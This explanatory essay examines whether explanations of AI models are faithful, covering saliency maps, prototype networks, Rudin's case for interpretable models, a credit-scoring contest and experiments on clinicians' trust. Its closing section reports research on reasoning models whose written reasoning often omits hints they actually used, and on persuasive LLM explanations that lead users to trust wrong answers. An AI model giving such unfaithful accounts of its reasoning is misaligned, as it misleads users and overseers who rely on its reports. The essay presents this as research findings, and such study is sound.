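Work from 2026 mostly treats randomisation as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a network but calls the result complementary, citing the test's known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that includes at least one randomisation test and separate measures of faithfulness and stability. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), whose title states its finding, includes tests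 that randomise ten layers of each network or shuffle the pixels of pet photographs.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A saliency map is plausible without being faithful when it outlines exactly the object a person expects but depends little on the model. Rudin doesn't usually use the word "plausibility". The distinction is often credited to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue for it forcefully in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), but they credit the definitions to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and trace the term "faithful" to work from 1985.

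Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. A saliency map makes no predictions, so researchers cannot measure its fidelity as they would a surrogate model's. Instead, they have to alter the image or the network and observe the effect.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten findings, using areas that two radiologists had outlined as the correct answer. Three other radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its brightest point fell inside the correct area 29.4% less often than the point the benchmark radiologists chose, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. The comparison included only images in which the network had correctly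 detected the finding, so misdiagnosis does not explain the gap.

The network detected medical devices in the X-rays very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the map fails to show what the network uses, or the network recognises devices from something around them. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is at fault.

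Agreement with radiologists therefore measures a map's plausibility. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier designed to be self-explanatory, gives the example of an enlarged heart. A radiologist outlines the whole organ, while a saliency map typically marks only the edges most useful to the network. The map looks worse than the outline but may be perfectly faithful. A map that looks convincing but is wrong is more dangerous. For example, a network might detect fractures from the letter that labels the left or right side of the film, while the map highlights the bones.

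### Methods that separate classes

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that some methods are built to distinguish classes, so one picture cannot condemn them all. Grad-CAM is the best-known example. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of grids $A^1, A^2, \ldots$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. For class $c$ with score $S_c$, Grad-CAM computes

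$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is positive if pattern $k$ counts in favour of the class and negative if it counts against. The final step erases any place where the evidence against the class is stronger.

In the earlier example, where the husky score is $3l$ and the flute score is $-l$, Grad-CAM would mark the outlines for the husky and leave the flute map blank, which is an improvement on the gradient map. If the flute score were $l$ instead, the two maps would match again, because the same patterns would support both labels.

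How well this works varies by method. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed parts of each scan in the order given by the map and tracked the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should collapse early, which gives a low score. They then repeated the test with each method's maps averaged over the three classes, so that the result was not specific to any class.

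| Order of removal | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage over a random order when its maps no longer distinguished between classes, which suggests that they had carried information about the class. Averaging made almost no difference for the last three methods in the table, as one would expect if their maps looked much the same for every class, like those in Rudin's figure. The comparison is imperfect because the averaged maps also treat negative gradients differently.

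Poolpol and colleagues found that the rankings also depend on how the test removes part of a scan. When they painted the parts black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, a difference within the margin of error. The scores in the table come from blocking those parts inside the network's calculation, which avoids feeding it unnatural images. In one malignant case they show, every class-specific map marked the lesion, although the methods' scores differed widely. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

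Even a method that separates classes perfectly addresses only part of Rudin's objection. A Grad-CAM map can show that one region supports "husky" and another supports "flute", but it doesn't show what the network detected in either region.

### The prototype network and its critics

Rudin's alternative for images is an interpretable network that she, Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). During training, the network selects small parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely each part resembles each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. It then displays the matching prototypes, with heatmaps marking where it found them. Rudin says that these explanations are the model's actual computations and that the networks are about as accurate as the black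 boxes they were built from. The original paper reports that they were somewhat less accurate than the best systems of the time.

The network does not compare pixels, however. It first converts each part of the image into a list of numbers $z$, and then compares that with the list $p$ for a prototype:

$$s(z,p) = \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert + \epsilon}.$$

The score rises as the distance between the lists shrinks, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it finite. A person can see both image parts but cannot see why their lists are close. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether parts the network scores as similar also look similar to people.

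They first added noise too faint to see to photographs of birds. The network still identified each species correctly, but it matched its prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. This result required deliberate tampering, and neural networks are known to be vulnerable to that.

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying because the problem it exposed could arise by accident. They saved the training images for half of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a hospital or laboratory pooled pictures from different sources. The network learned to rely on the traces of compression. When they gave it uncompressed versions of the same test images, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although people could barely see a difference. A user reading the explanation would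 have seen one bird's head matched with another, with no sign that compression mattered.

Neither experiment shows that the network's similarity scores are misreported, and those scores do determine the prediction. Rudin's claim holds to that extent, and an ordinary saliency map offers no such guarantee. But the JPEG result shows that her criticism also applies to the prototype network, because the heatmap shows which parts were compared but not which property made them similar. The survey's claim that such networks show how they use each part of an image is therefore too strong. Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as a call for caution and report that training on altered images makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

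Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against accepting Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models without scrutiny. They want researchers to test such models for faithfulness as they would post-hoc explanations, and to measure faithfulness by degree, because nearly every method would fail a strict pass-or-fail test. A short points table would pass easily. A user can check the prototype network's final sum in the same way, but the similarities it adds up come from a part of the network that nobody can read.

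## Whether explanations make people trust a faulty model

Misleading explanations do harm mainly when people rely on them, and Rudin thinks people do. In HealthExec's *Prominent tech scholar*, she objects that people who offer such explanations give everyone the false impression that they know how the model works. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues argue that explanations lend authority to black boxes and often serve as an excuse for using them. They add that a reasonable-looking explanation can undermine the search for an interpretable model that predicts equally well.

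Researchers can test whether explanations make people trust a faulty model by giving people the model with and without an explanation. It is harder to test whether explanations discourage the search for simpler models, because nobody knows what an organisation would otherwise have built. Rudin's main evidence on that second question comes from a contest.

### The 2018 credit-scoring contest

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018. It gave entrants about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 variables from each applicant's credit record. They had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half did.

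Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin wrote about the contest in 2019. According to their abstract, reproduced in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to create a complicated black box and explain it, but one team broke the rules by submitting an interpretable model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe this entry, which came from Rudin's team, in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. It sorts the variables into ten groups, such as missed payments and length of credit history. Within each group, an applicant gets points for falling above or below certain thresholds, and the model converts the total into a probability of default. A weighted sum of the ten probabilities determines the final risk. The model also satisfies constraints that lenders need, for example that a longer credit history can never raise the risk.

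Chen and colleagues compared models by accuracy and by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. If $r$ is the predicted risk, $x^+$ a randomly chosen applicant who defaulted and $x^-$ one who did not, then

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(r(x^+) > r(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x^+) = r(x^-)\big).$$

The model from Rudin's team has an AUC of 0.806, which means that in about 81 of every 100 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, it gives the defaulter the higher risk. A model that ranks applicants at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

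| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's team | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression, with thresholds | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), with thresholds | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network, with thresholds | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression, original variables | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), original variables | 70.9% | 0.782 |

In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin rounds the best black-box results to 73% and 0.80. Her team's lead is less than one percentage point, and accuracy varied by about two points across the ten test sets, so the result is best treated as a tie. That is enough to support her argument that the black box was unnecessary. Converting the variables into thresholds raised the accuracy of plain logistic regression by 3.2 points, so it mattered more than the choice among the leading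 models.

Rudin's team won FICO's Recognition Award. First prize went to IBM for a model based on six questions that, by Rudin's figures, had an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUC of 0.62. According to FICO, the winning score depended on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the prediction, and how quickly that person could read them. A model with six questions is also easy to follow, so the judges did not insist on a black box. FICO describes the task as building models that are both highly accurate and explainable, which is looser than Rudin and Radin's version. Yet it announced that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable," which credits complex algorithms with what simple ones achieved and is close to the habit Rudin criticizes.

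Rudin's team also supplied post-hoc summaries. In one, a rejected applicant was told that the model had predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts were less than 48 months old on average. Chen and colleagues call these "summary-explanations" and say they show patterns in the predictions without reproducing the model's calculation, which the applicant can inspect separately.

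Rudin proposed in 2019 that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that they would have to try simpler models.

### Mistakes in the inputs

Rudin also argues that explanations hide a practical weakness of complicated models, which is that people make mistakes when entering the data. Her slides cite Glenn Rodriguez, who lost a bid for parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. If a clerk fills in 137 items and gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a form is

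$$1 - 0.99^{137} \approx 0.75.$$

Assuming that 1% of items contain a mistake, about 5% of forms for a model with five inputs would have at least one. The violent score uses at most 26 of the items, so no more than 23% of forms would contain a mistake that could change it.

The slides say that "XAI", short for explainable AI, won't help. An explanation takes the entered values as given, so it could describe perfectly how the model reached a score from the wrong facts. But a defendant with only one prior arrest might notice the error if a feature attribution listed four. Rudin credits interpretable models with this benefit in Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, where she says that someone refused a loan might notice that the model used incorrect data. In either case, the person finds the mistake by seeing the inputs, which an official could also show them by handing over the completed form. A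 short model's advantage here is that it has fewer entries to get wrong.

### Experiments on trust

Rudin does not want people to trust interpretable models automatically. The survey says these models let users decide whether to trust them, which may lead to distrust. A good experiment therefore has to check whether people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, since a general rise in trust could be good or bad.

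Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, published in *JAMA* in 2023. As The Hospitalist reported, they showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They worked alone on two cases, saw AI predictions for six, and received advice from a hypothetical colleague on one. Three cases used deliberately biased models, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Only one group of clinicians saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had supposedly used.

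| Change from baseline accuracy of 73% | Without explanations (231 clinicians) | With explanations (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious, as the biased models relied entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. The researchers expected clinicians to notice the faults and disregard the predictions, but the explanations had almost no effect. Accuracy dropped mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

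This result should disappoint regulators who hope that explanations will protect patients from biased models, but it doesn't confirm Rudin's claim about authority. If the explanations had made the faulty models more persuasive, clinicians who saw explanations should have lost more accuracy than those who didn't, but they lost about two points less. The experiment also didn't include an interpretable model, so it doesn't show whether one would have protected patients better.

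Other medical studies have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice, which is the effect a useful explanation should have. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, found a similar pattern. After wrong predictions, users' confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without them. After correct predictions, it rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without them. The standard errors were too large to tell whether the explanations made a difference.

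Saliency maps sometimes add little to the benefit of seeing the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The second increase was not statistically significant.

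*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) provides the best support for Rudin's claim. In this online experiment, people saw one of three amounts of explanation for a biased model. The added material, such as accuracy statistics, did not help anyone judge whether the model was fair, but according to the paper it led to unjustified support for the model. Everything in the explanations was correct, so making them more faithful would not have solved the problem.

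Interpretable models can mislead people as well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used plots to look for common problems in a model. Some plots came from SHAP and others from a generalised additive model, a type Rudin recommends, which adds up a separate curve for each variable. The data scientists trusted both tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The curves in an additive model are the model itself, so even a completely faithful display can give false confidence.

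Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the effects of transparency more directly. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight variables. Some could see how the model calculated the price, while others saw only its estimate. People who saw the workings of the two-variable model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

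This seriously weakens the idea that transparency alone protects people from errors. It is less damaging to Rudin's account of the manhole project, where engineers who knew the subject had time to study the models and could ask her to change them. People doing a short online task did not have that time and could not ask for changes.

### Flaws that explanations have exposed

Post-hoc explanations have sometimes made people less willing to trust a bad model. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs where wolves appeared in snow and huskies did not. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

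The students succeeded where Jabbour's clinicians failed, probably in part because the students were asked to judge the classifier while the clinicians were diagnosing patients. Fewer of the clinicians would have known how an image model can go wrong.

Rudin accepts that explanations can expose such faults. Her 2019 article discusses a network, trained on X-rays by Zech and colleagues, that was picking up the word "portable", a label for the type of X-ray machine. She writes that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", the problem would never have gone unnoticed. Heatmaps of medical images sometimes highlight surgical staples, pen marks and traces of the scanner. If a network relies on pen marks, a heatmap that highlights them is a useful warning, although *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* treats such heatmaps as misleading explanations.

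Rudin's concession may be too generous. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in training images so that they knew what each network had learned to rely on. They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, measures of a network's response to a chosen concept, and methods that find the most influential training examples. None worked well when the user didn't already know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The attributions also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a planted cue when it didn't. Oh defends post-hoc methods but lists this study among the evidence that they are unreliable.

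In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far cancer has spread, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but not check how the system reached its overall classification. Radiologists most trusted the type of explanation that resembled their own clinical reasoning. That resemblance makes an explanation plausible, but doesn't show that it is faithful to how the system works.

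### Noisy problems and language models

Rudin's argument that explanations keep unnecessary black boxes in use depends on an interpretable model being available. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that one is available mainly for "noisy" problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with identical credit records may take out the same loan, and only one may repay it. Noise makes complicated models generalise poorly to new data, so developers have to choose from simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. The credit contest fits this pattern, since the best methods all reached an accuracy of roughly 73% or 74%.

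In a non-noisy problem, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, the input determines the answer. Rudin puts image recognition and language processing in this category, and acknowledges that extremely complex neural networks dominate both. Her other claim, that interpretable networks can match black boxes on images, therefore rests on experiments with particular networks, such as the one that compares birds with prototypes, rather than on her theory. Medicine includes both noisy and non-noisy problems. A tumour is either visible on a scan or not, but nobody can be certain which healthy patients will develop one.

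Rudin has no interpretable replacement for large language models. She told Gulan that the field does not even have a definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT. In August 2026 she told Scallan that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable".

Other researchers have tested whether the reasons these models write for their own answers are faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, this indicated that it had used the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

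Written reasons can also persuade people that a wrong answer is right. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who found a model's reasoning helpful tended to believe its answer, and users became worse at spotting errors as explanations became more convincing. Users found the reasoning unhelpful for 36% of questions, and summaries of it unhelpful for 43.6%. Most of the answers in those cases were wrong, so poor explanations protected users by making them suspicious. Explanations that gave reasons for and against an answer worked best. Users found them helpful 72.4% of the time, and in those cases they judged the answers most accurately and were least likely to trust a wrong one.
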